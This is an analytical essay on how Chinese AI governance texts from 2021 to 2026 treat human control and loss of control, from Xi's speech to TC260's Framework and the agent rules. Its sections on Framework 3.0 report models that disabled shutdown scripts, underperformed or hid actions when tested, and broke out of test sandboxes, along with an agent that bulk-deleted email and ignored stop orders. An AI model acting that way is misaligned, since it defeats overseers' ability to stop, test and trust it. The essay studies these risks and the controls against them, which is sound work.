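- Nobody should use an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation, or interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order.
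- Every country may develop and use AI on equal terms, whatever its social system.

Individuals keep general protections for their privacy and lawful interests and against discrimination. A government could cite the Initiative to object to a foreign chatbot, but the Initiative contains no provision that would entitle a person to switch one off.

Not all the documents from 2021 to 2026 include a clause on human control. The World AI Conference of July 2025 issued China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which has thirteen points. In the unofficial English of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "security and controllability" is one of six guiding principles, along with respect for sovereignty and a focus on development, but there is no such clause. The tenth point, on safety, covers risk testing, sharing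 information on threats, emergency response, and tracing AI services. The drafters may have thought that "controllable" already covered human control. If so, they treated a property of the technology as if it were the exercise of human power, although a system can be controllable while nobody is controlling it.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi brought the clause back in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), where he also said more about risk than the 2025 plan did. He began with the Dartmouth workshop, where scholars had first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence seventy years earlier, and then compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He went on to ask four questions, about living with thinking machines, security, ethics and the gap between rich and poor countries. The bilingual text translates the first as "How to get along with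 thinking machines?", but a more literal translation of the Chinese would be how humankind should get along with machines once they begin to think.

In the next paragraph Xi gave China's general answer, that "all countries" should take a people-centred approach, and introduced four observations. Most of the Chinese sentences that follow have no subject, and the official English version adds "we". Since he had just addressed all countries, "we" most naturally means governments.

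In his first observation, he called for open source, sharing and cooperation, and described AI as moving from the digital world into the physical one. He did not discuss how open source fits with the control he went on to demand.

In the next paragraph, on risk, he said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity", which is hard to reconcile with the thinking machines of his opening. He said governments should take seriously both "inherent and secondary risks". He defined neither term, but inherent risks are probably those that arise in the technology itself, and secondary risks those that come from its effects in the world. He named four means of control: laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. States build all four, and three of them appear in his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo. The list does not include a user's right to leave or stop a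 system. The sentence ends with a call to prevent abuse and malicious use, followed by the sixteen characters.

Xi then turned to rivalry between states. In the official English, he called on all countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" when dealing with AI, and said that no country should put its own security ahead of everyone else's. He named no country. The 2023 Initiative is more explicit, opposing technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that cut the global AI supply chain. But the Initiative put those complaints in a separate clause from human control, while Xi in 2026 put the two side by side.

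Xi did not make clear how the two points connect. The Chinese text joins them only with 同时, "at the same time", which does not make either depend on the other. The two meanings of 安全 hold the paragraph together, as the word appears five times, first for the safety of AI and then for the security of nations. One reasonable argument for linking the points, which Xi did not make, is that countries that treat each other's AI as a threat will not share warnings about dangerous systems, so rivalry weakens human control. The pairing also makes one possible method of control harder to justify, because a government that wanted to keep dangerous AI out of a rival's hands would do so in the name of national security. China itself proposed export licences for AI on partly similar grounds three months later.

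State media handled the human-control clause and the sentence on national security differently. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) combined them in one sentence, in which Xi stresses human control and urges all sides to oppose overstretching national security. *AI Development Must Not Harm Diversity of Civilizations* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, made one the reason for the other, quoting Xi as saying that opposition to such practices is needed "to ensure that artificial intelligence remains under human control". Neither the Chinese nor the official English text supports that version. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, separated them for its domestic audience. It used the human-control clause as the headline of a video clip and ended the accompanying text just before the sentence on national security. The clip was one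 of several from the speech, so the text may have been cut only to keep it short.

The third observation, on civilisations, adds a different kind of control. Xi said that people must shape the values of AI "with humanity's common values". Doing so would guide a system's behaviour in advance, including when nobody is monitoring it, whereas halting a system controls it while it runs. Xi did not list the values in Shanghai, but the Initiative does: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Few governments would reject any of these words, but many would disagree about what "democracy" requires of an AI system such as a chatbot. In the same paragraph, Xi asked that AI not erode the uniqueness of national cultures, and the 2021 norms similarly combine shared human values with compliance with "national or regional ethics". In practice, each state would decide for itself what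 the common values mean, as China does when it holds chatbots to "core socialist values".

Xi's last observation concerned the United Nations and help for developing countries. He wanted countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards and to reach a governance framework by broad consensus. Turning to China's own record, he said that the country was improving its laws and ethical rules to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, but did not mention a rider. He then presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as a Chinese response to calls from developing countries, and promised them 5,000 training places over five years.

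Xi mentions loss of control only near the end of his speech. In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against 失控 (loss of control). The official English mentions both the speed and the measures, but not that faster progress calls for prompter action. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, a subject TC260's Framework had covered earlier. She also mentions an essay published the day before in the Party's top theory journal, which uses human control in a wider sense that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The English summary in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) leaves out Xi's sentence on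 loss of control.

After the warning, Xi said that people should always guide AI with "human wisdom and international consensus". This is the closest the speech comes to an answer about who decides for humankind. Consensus among states is at least a procedure, but it is slow for an emergency and gives no role to anyone below the level of a government.

### What the documents leave open

None of the six documents defines "human". The word refers to individual users in 2021 and to the human species in 2023, although the sixteen characters are identical in both. The documents also don't specify who may halt a system. The 2021 norms come closest. They give people in general a right to stop a system and require suppliers to help "relevant parties", but don't identify those parties.

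The documents also do not cover what happens when people disagree. Suppose a city uses AI to control its traffic lights and the system starts sending lorries past a school. Parents want it turned off at once, the transport department wants to keep it running until the evening rush is over, and the supplier says a software update will fix it. All three positions are forms of human control. Under the 2021 norms, the parents could claim a right to halt the system, but the public interest has priority, and the committee did not say who judges it. The 2023 and 2026 texts would support the parents' case less, since the developer's duty and the government's monitoring are both compatible with leaving the system on.

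Statements of principle rarely go into such matters, which laws and technical rules exist to settle. But the 2021 committee wrote specific rights into one, and later drafters, working with its exact words, chose not to keep them.

### The official answer

The principle documents have no separate clause on which humans control AI, and for officials they do not need one. The documents do not set out the reasoning, but its parts appear in official texts. According to these texts, AI exists to serve people and the Party serves the people. The Party's constitution adds that the Party has no special interests of its own apart from those of the working class and the broad masses. On this reasoning, the people control AI when bodies under the Party's leadership control it, and asking "which people?" assumes a conflict that should not arise.

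"People-centred" translates two different Chinese phrases, which obscures a step in this reasoning for English readers. 以人为本, which appears in the 2021 norms, the 2023 Initiative and Xi's Shanghai speech, takes human beings (人) as the foundation and could apply to anyone in any country. 以人民为中心 centres on 人民, the people as a political body in whose name the Party governs, so it already assumes that the Party speaks for them. The State Council used this second phrase in the 2017 plan and again in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. In the opinions, the phrase follows a reference to Xi Jinping Thought and comes shortly before 安全可控.

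The official case for delegating control is stronger than foreign readers may think. Every large society delegates control over dangerous technology. No government lets each citizen switch off the power grid, for example. Some institution has to act for the public, and a single line of authority can act quickly when a system goes wrong.

The argument is weak because it assumes that the institution's interests and the public's always coincide, and offers no way to find out when they do not. The 2021 committee did not rely on this assumption. It counted planning, lawmaking and supervision, which are the work of officials, as "management activities", and in Article 7 it asked for clear limits on officials' power over AI. The same article forbids them from improperly using that power to infringe the lawful rights and interests of individuals, companies and other organisations.

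## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The documents that set out principles call for human control but hardly describe how people might lose it. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, first tried to describe this in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised the description every September since. For the 2026 version, it brought in research institutes, companies and official bodies such as the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

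### Version 1.0: a future rival

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists AI escaping human control as the last of 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. In the official English version, the risk is that AI will acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese version is more cautious. As Reuters paraphrases it in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 held only that such a future could not be ruled out, and that AI might then compete with humans for control.

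Engineers could observe most of the steps in this scenario, such as a system renting a server or copying its own files, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. The danger does not depend on self-awareness, since a system could gather resources and copy itself without it.

TC260 also used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense in the same version. Its list of real-world risks includes AI in finance, energy, telecoms and traffic failing because of misuse or an outside attack, with loss of control named as one type of failure alongside interruptions and declining performance. A self-driving car that swerves off the road is out of control in this sense, even though it is not competing with humans for control.

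The remedies in 1.0 fit the ordinary sense of loss of control much better than the scenario of a runaway system. TC260 proposed two technical measures for ethical risks as a group. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The second measure would help against a runaway system only if the system ran in one of those places. Elsewhere TC260 called for registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed a certain threshold. Registration could in principle identify a dangerous model wherever it ran, but TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a "declaration"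 of goals and principles, which fairly describes how it handled this risk.

### Version 2.0: a sudden leap

TC260 made the scenario more specific in version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. According to The Straits Times, the new text says that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and then gain resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would make loss of control harder to prevent, because existing safeguards would be based on tests of a much weaker system. If abilities grow gradually, testers can find a dangerous skill while it is still weak, and developers can add safeguards in time.

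The committee also added a fifth governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix of basic principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix requires both ultimate human control and value alignment, which means making a system's behaviour fit the values people want it to have. Ultimate control lets someone overrule the system when it goes wrong. Alignment is supposed to make this rarely necessary, and it is the only protection left if a leap in capability makes human control ineffective. But someone still has to decide which values to build in, because a requirement of "value alignment" doesn't specify them.

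An expert commentator later wrote on the CAC's website that the fifth principle guards against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to a scenario of "AI breaking loose". The commentary is not a rule, and publishing it does not commit the CAC to every sentence, but it makes clear that 失控 in the principle is not a warning about unruly content or users.

Other Chinese experts took the danger seriously but did not think it urgent. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a report by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, proposes ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The report rated data leaks from chatbots as medium priority. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in very advanced AI as "medium-low", because CAICT judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.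 It still recommended monitoring these risks over the long term. This common method of ranking risks depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood, which a sudden leap in AI capabilities would invalidate.

Among foreign analyses, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads version 2.0 as a standards roadmap that showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. It places that concern alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content and does not treat either as a cover for the other. This reading fits the Framework better than Colville's conclusion that the companies understand 安全 primarily as political security. TC260 did not need to write about self-replication to control content, and nobody abroad had forced the committee to include it.

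The other changes in version 2.0 were more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a scheme for grading risks and a third class of risk, now called derivative, which covers wider effects such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. TC260 also organised its guidance by stages in the life of a system, where version 1.0 had addressed it to developers, service providers, users in key fields and the general public.

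### Version 3.0: agents, robots and models that resist shutdown

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, and its preface presents it as part of the search for answers to Xi's four questions. The fifth principle keeps its heading from 2.0, but the text under it now follows Xi almost word for word, with the same four means of control and the same sixteen characters at the end. TC260 also named loss of control over the behaviour of AI agents, which Xi had not mentioned, as a prominent risk that needs stronger prevention.

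In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress as models learn, optimise and improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is similar to the leap described in 2.0, but TC260 thinks this process has begun.

The evidence comes in the part on inherent risks, where the committee lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" as a risk of the models themselves. A model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive the people who evaluate it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box, which cites industry reports, describes three kinds of case:

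- Some models, on receiving a user's order to shut down, carried on with their task by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- Some models, trying to raise their test scores, used weaknesses in the test environment to break out of it and intrude into real systems outside.

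TC260 doesn't name the models or the reports, so a reader cannot tell from the box how often the behaviour occurred or under what conditions. The third case resembles the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. The committee concludes in the box that such behaviour calls into question whether people can operate and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests still work.

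The cases describe a different danger from the one in 1.0, where AI seeks power and competes with humanity. In a passage of 3.0 on cyberattacks, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules to complete it, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. A company could therefore lose control of an agent that has no wish for power and is trying to finish the job the company gave it.

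The human in these cases is variously the user whose shutdown order the model ignores, the tester it deceives and, in the fifth principle, humankind. TC260's phrase about refusing a user's instructions is especially awkward because, taken literally, it covers a chatbot that declines to answer a political question, even though Chinese content rules require it to decline. TC260 must mean unintended refusals, since the heading concerns behaviour that deviates from expectations. But then which refusals count as a loss of control depends on whose expectations apply, and nothing in the wording suggests that a user's come before a regulator's when the two conflict.

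In the same part, TC260 acknowledges that others may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It faults closed models because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders cannot easily check them. The acknowledged risks of open models matter for China's own policy because, a month later, the Commerce Ministry's draft made open release one of the easiest ways to export a leading model.

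Agents and robots are the largest additions to the list of risks. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that what agents do online now has effects in the physical world, in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). For agents, TC260 names four groups of risk:

- identity and permissions, for instance when an attacker steals an agent's credentials or its owner gives it too much access;
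- reasoning and planning, when the agent misunderstands what its user wants or an attacker hijacks its goal;
- tools, when someone tampers with a tool the agent uses or with the answers it gets back;
- memory, when stored information is false, contaminated or stolen.

Robots, which the Framework calls embodied AI, could misperceive the world, injure people, encourage emotional dependence and fail in groups. In a group failure, one machine going out of control in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles can set off a chain of accidents. Here 失控 ("loss of control") again has its everyday sense.

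### From risk grade to retirement

The appendix on agents takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the appendix's measures to managing staff, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. If a hospital wanted an agent to order its medical supplies, the measures would apply roughly in the following order.

The first step is to grade the system's risk. In version 2.0, TC260 based the grade on the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, and version 3.0 also has five. The hospital's agent would presumably get a higher grade than one that orders office stationery, and a higher grade still if a thousand hospitals used it. The hospital or its supplier would grade the agent using criteria from national standards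 and health-sector rules.

This grading method suits a product in use better than a model under development. A new model in a laboratory has few users and no fixed setting, so two of the three factors would lower its grade, unless a very high level of intelligence is enough by itself for a high grade. However, the third case in the box happened during a test. SESEC reports that TC260 was preparing a national standard on grading, whose title refers to AI "application".

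Next, whoever runs the hospital's computer systems would give the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. The other systems could then distinguish the pharmacist's orders from those the agent places for her, and investigators could trace a mistake afterwards.

Least privilege means the agent gets only the access its task requires. The hospital's agent might read stock levels and draft orders, but it could not see patient records or make payments. The administrators would set these limits, though they depend on the developer to build an agent that can work within them. Of all the measures, this one addresses the scenario in 1.0 most directly, because a system with few permissions has little means of gathering resources. It does not stop a model from breaking out through a flaw in the surrounding software.

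The agent must wait for a person's approval before carrying out high-risk operations. In the hospital, the head of purchasing might have to approve any order above a certain sum. Someone must first decide which operations count as high-risk, and if the list is too long, a busy manager will approve everything without reading it. The hospital would have the final say on an order, as users should over an agent's autonomous decisions under the CAC's May 2026 policy on agents.

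The emergency stop is for cases when these limits fail. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily describes such a case from February 2026. A company executive connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its working memory and lost this instruction. It began to delete emails in bulk and did not stop at once when the executive repeatedly told it to, so the executive had to shut down the computer by hand.

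Fu Shan, an expert at CAICT, concludes that agents need an independent and verifiable identity, because software that cannot tell an agent's actions from a user's cannot set separate limits for the agent. But identity without those limits would not have saved the emails. The instruction to ask first was only text that the agent was supposed to remember. If the mail system had required a click from the user before deleting anything, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm. Similarly, a stop works reliably only if it cuts off the agent's access or power from outside, without relying on the agent to obey.

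Several people could hold such a switch, including the user, the operator's engineers and the developer. In version 1.0, TC260 asked for emergency controls only in key sectors. In version 3.0, it names interruptibility as a problem for models in general and includes emergency response in its fifth principle. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that companies should improve their internal emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with faults. In the hospital, the supplier could perhaps halt all its agents at once. This would protect every customer if the model became dangerous, but an unnecessary halt would leave them all without an ordering system.

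The last stage is retirement. When the hospital replaces the agent, its administrators withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. Otherwise a forgotten agent, or anyone who found its password, could keep that access for years.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told CCTV News that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. More tests alone would not solve the problem, because the box describes models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Three layers of checking add little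 if they all rely on the same misleading result. The checkers would need evidence that the model cannot influence, such as logs from the systems it works with.

Most of these measures would be familiar to security engineers in any country, and none depends on China's political system. They work best on the AI agents of 2026. Permissions and approval would offer much less protection against a system that had advanced far beyond its developers' understanding, and the outcome would depend more on how the developers had trained it.

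### What stands beside loss of control

The same lists also include very different dangers. The table sorts the main ones by the three kinds of control. Its entries for version 3.0 combine the official text with the OhmyNews account.

| Risk or principle | Where it stands | Where the danger comes from | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI competes with humans for control | 1.0, ethical risks | The AI system | Human |
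| Models resist shutdown or deceive testers | 3.0, inherent risks | The AI system | Human |
| Content that threatens ideological security | 1.0, cyberspace risks; 3.0, according to OhmyNews | People who produce or spread it with AI | Party |
| Cognitive warfare | 1.0, cognitive risks; 3.0, according to OhmyNews | Those who use AI to sway opinion, including across borders | Party and national |
| Foreign export controls cut off supplies | 1.0 and 3.0, inherent risks | Other governments | National |
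| Respect for national sovereignty | 1.0, general principles; 3.0, appendix on trustworthy AI, according to OhmyNews | Other states and foreign suppliers | National |

"Ideological security" means, roughly, the safety of the Party's ideas and of its authority over public opinion. Version 1.0 of the framework lists it among the things that AI-generated content may threaten, in a long sentence that also covers false information, bias, privacy and copyright. Cognitive warfare is the use of AI to spread fake news and extremist material, interfere in other countries' affairs and shape public values through social media bots. TC260's remedy was more research on tools that detect AI-generated content. In both cases the AI does what its user wants, so human control in the ordinary sense offers no protection.

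OhmyNews reports the item on supplies accurately. In section 2.1.4 of version 3.0, TC260 writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral coercive measures to block the global AI supply chain, which threatens supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The wording is a little harsher than in version 1.0, which referred to technology barriers and export restrictions. TC260 oddly classes this risk as inherent in AI, together with hallucinations and models that refuse to shut down, although an export ban is a foreign government's decision and not a model's behavior.

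One possible explanation is that the committee sorted risks by the part of the system they affect. Chips belong to the computing infrastructure, so anything that threatens them goes there, whether it is a hidden flaw or a trade ban. This classification still helps China's diplomats, who can present American export controls as a threat to AI safety. In version 1.0, TC260 also treated China's own export controls as a safeguard, telling Chinese suppliers that they should comply with export control requirements when providing models and algorithms abroad.

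The general principles in version 1.0 of the framework included safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but those in version 3.0 do not. According to OhmyNews, respect for sovereignty is now one of the principles of trustworthy AI, as is a right not to be forced to take sides. That right probably concerns countries under pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology. Neither principle would make it easier to stop a system that has gone wrong, but both now appear under the same appendix title as rules for trustworthy systems.

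The framework's general principles expanded between versions 1.0 and 3.0 to include human survival. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In version 3.0, it lists the public's rights first, then the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humankind. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

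OhmyNews argues that Americans think of AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while China thinks of it as technology escaping from the order of state and society, with American export controls as one of the dangers. Its description of China fits the Framework's items on ideology and supply well. But it leaves out the box on shutdown, which is about technology escaping from the people who run it, the fear OhmyNews assigns to the Americans. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The Framework supports his claim that they agree on the risks. It offers little evidence either way on priorities, because TC260 grades individual applications and does not rank the dangers on its own list.

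Some dangers on the list also share a remedy. In 3.0, TC260 warns that insufficient safety alignment in training leaves a model unable to absorb safety rules, and that false or biased training data can upset the alignment of its values and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content. It also describes attackers who trick a model into bypassing its guardrails and producing such information. Engineers can therefore use the same techniques to make a model follow safety rules and to stop it from producing illegal information. The mandatory filing checks for prohibited political content before launch.

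### How a voluntary text gains force

Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the content of version 3.0 as recommendations when he introduced it to reporters the day after its release. Wen told CCTV News that the Framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler when they supervise companies, so companies have to meet it themselves first. The English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is milder. It calls the Framework a benchmark that regulators "may follow" and omits the point that companies have to meet it first.

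Wen also expects companies to earn customers' trust by following the framework. A more tangible reward may come from the regulatory sandboxes in 3.0, which are supervised trials of new products, unrelated to the closed environments that models escape from. OhmyNews reports that these trials will have entry conditions for each sector and will exempt participants from liability in certain circumstances. A company that wants the exemption would then have a reason to accept the rest of the framework.

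According to OhmyNews, the Framework informs national standards, which then inform detailed rules for each industry and, finally, how companies grade their own systems. The planned standard on grading would be the clearest example. Ideas also move from national documents into the Framework. China had already issued GB/Z 185-2026, a national document on agent identity, before version 3.0 of the Framework made identity part of a larger scheme. The GB/Z prefix marks a guidance document, which has less force than a mandatory GB standard.

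Companies also take part. In September 2026, days before TC260 released 3.0, the Cyber Security Association of China started work on two group standards, which are voluntary standards issued by an association. Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, is drafting them with research institutes, telecoms operators and internet firms. Science and Technology Daily reports that one covers agents' identity and authorisation, including permissions that the system activates for a task and withdraws afterwards. The other covers monitoring agents while they work, to detect and deal with departures from the user's intention. Tang Ning, of an association of cybersecurity companies, told CCTV News that group standards can become industry and national standards. A company that helps write them can therefore shape later rules, as Baidu and others did with the 2023 rules on generative AI,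 and make sure its own products already comply.

Chinese authorities have begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse says would be the first of its kind in the world. It is not yet clear whether the standard will include the measures in the appendix. If it does, an operator that leaves an agent with too much access, or lets it make a high-risk payment without approval, could be violating the Cybersecurity Law.

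## The user's final say in the 2026 rules on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, four months before TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly published the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Under item 6, the user of an AI agent, rather than "humans" in general, keeps the final decision over what the agent does by itself.

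The Opinions have 38 numbered items, and most promote agents. Nineteen describe uses the agencies want, from crop advice to court paperwork, and ten deal with safety and governance. *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (Geopolitechs), which includes a full translation, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

### Three classes of decision

In item 6, the agencies call for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

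- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises it;
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously.

Under the 2026 rules, the user must have the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final power to decide on them. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

The agencies did not sort any actual decisions into these classes. Geopolitechs lists some that product designers will have to classify, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. Until a standard or a sector regulator settles such cases, the developer will decide how to classify them, and the user will choose among the settings the developer has built. Item 13 likewise leaves the rights of the two sides to platform rules and user agreements.

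The agencies also did not specify when the user must be able to decide. If an agent books a hotel room with free cancellation, the user can still cancel it afterwards. For actions that cannot be undone, such as emailing a customer, the final say is useful only if the agent must wait for the user's decision before acting.

Item 6 opens by making the user's powers subject to "laws, regulations, social morality, and ethical norms". The user therefore ranks above the agent but below the law and some standards that are vaguer than law.

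The 2021 ethical norms gave humans in general a right to halt an AI system. The 2026 Opinions are narrower: they give users a say over an agent's decisions and do not mention halting the system. But they are firmer in that they specify who holds the power, which the 2023 Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech do not.

### What "loss of operational control" covers

Item 8 lists data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and "loss of operational control" as security risks of agents. The agencies did not define the last term. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official at the press briefing used the term 行为失控, loss of control over behaviour, alongside privacy leaks and actions beyond an agent's authority. The official blamed all three on agents' high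 autonomy and extensive permissions. Listed with these risks, the phrase suggests a fault in a working product more than a system competing with humankind.

Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, told a security conference that the danger from agents had grown from technical faults to 决策失控 (decisions out of control), according to an *Economic Daily* article that Xinhua republished in July. He said that after a small error or disturbance, an agent may act in ways people did not expect, with unpredictable consequences. He also asked who is responsible when an agent signs a contract or exceeds its authority. The Opinions leave that question to later rules.

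The Chinese text of item 2, which Sinocism prints beside its English version, is about building better tools for the industry and imposes no duty on any particular company. Reuters overstated this when it reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in September, that the rules "require developers" to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The Chinese term for the behaviour is 非合规行为, "non-compliant behaviour". An agent that carries out its user's illegal order is non-compliant, even though the user controls it completely.

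Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think the more catastrophic scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can still restrict an agent with computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. This is a good argument for most office software, because an agent with a spending limit of 500 yuan cannot lose 5,000. But the argument holds only if the agent cannot change the limit, and in September TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts and broken out of test environments.

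### Filing, testing and recall

The Opinions also give regulators control over agents. Under item 11, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Filing and testing would normally come before a product is widely used. A recall can remove an agent already in use from every customer at once, which no single user can do.

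Item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, medical diagnosis, government approvals, the courts and public security. Item 3 offers another clue, since the agencies support mandatory standards there for healthcare, transport, media and public security. An AI agent in media is unlikely to injure anyone, so including that sector suggests that the agencies were also thinking about content.

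For low-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, item 11 relies on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform and industry rules. The item does not require officials to examine an ordinary office agent before it reaches users.

### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, and much of the text sets tasks for the government and industry to "explore", "improve" or "study". Some trade notes mistakenly say the Opinions have been binding since 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the State Council's English website, calls the Opinions implementation guidelines. A Chinese legal commentary on the website Mondaq uses the nickname 智能体新规, "new rules on agents", but classes them as a policy document.

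The 15 July date belongs to a separate set of rules on human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that act as companions or imitate people. The South China Morning Post reported that these rules took effect on that day, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling humanlike custom "agents" as it approached. The use of the word "agents" for these chatbots probably helped to cause the confusion, and articles that treat the texts together may have done so too. *China's new AI rules*, by Sarah Zhao, for example, presents the ethics measures, the agent policy and the human-like rules as three developments of July 2026, although the agent policy dates from May.

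Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, published in October, describes the May document as policy guidance and the human-like rules as in force. It reports that the government still intends to write specific rules for agents under its plan for digital development up to 2030. The plan also calls for the usage rate of agents and smart devices to rise from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 90 per cent. It does not yet settle how an agent will show that it has authority to act for someone, on which item 6 depends.

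The Opinions can still affect companies, because ministries can use them when writing binding rules, and the filing and recall measures in item 11 are based on other laws and standards that are binding. But a user whose agent ignored her final decision could not win a case by citing item 6 alone. She would have to rely on her contract, or on consumer or data protection law.

### Leaving a chatbot, and reviewing one

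The rules on human-like services protect the user's power to leave an interaction, which the Opinions omit. In the draft that the CAC published in December 2025, companies offering emotional companionship had to give users an easy way to leave and could not obstruct them. If a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. After two hours of continuous use, the company had to remind the user to take a break. The power to leave is similar to the right to withdraw from an interaction in the 2021 norms, but the draft explicitly placed a duty on companies.

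The danger here is emotional dependence, and the user's power to leave is small. Leaving ends only her own conversation, and the system keeps running for other users. The draft also limited her control in emergencies. If she talked about killing herself, a human employee had to take over the conversation, whether or not she wanted this.

The 2026 ethics measures give users an even smaller role. The measures require internal reviews, which take place mainly while developers are still building a system. Users may benefit from a careful review, but it gives them no way to stop the system later.

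### The mandatory standard

The user's final say is most likely to gain legal force through the planned mandatory national standard on AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China ordered the project on 27 June 2026, under the official English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" (国家标准委 2026). Drafting had begun by September. The agency allowed 18 months, the longest period for any of the 29 mandatory standards on the same list, so the drafters should finish around the end of 2027.

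The order places the standard under the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the CAC's Party name, and gives the technical work to TC260. The three drafting bodies, none of which represents users, are the telecoms operator China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

According to a trade newspaper article republished by Xinhua, the standard will cover agents offered to the public and provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The drafters aim to turn general safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. The article lists the main dangers as information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and actions that depart from the user's intention. The last danger could lead to a test of item 6, in which a laboratory might, for instance, tell an agent to wait for approval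 and count how often it acts without it. The article doesn't mention the user's final decision. It describes the project as a way to win influence over international rules on agents.

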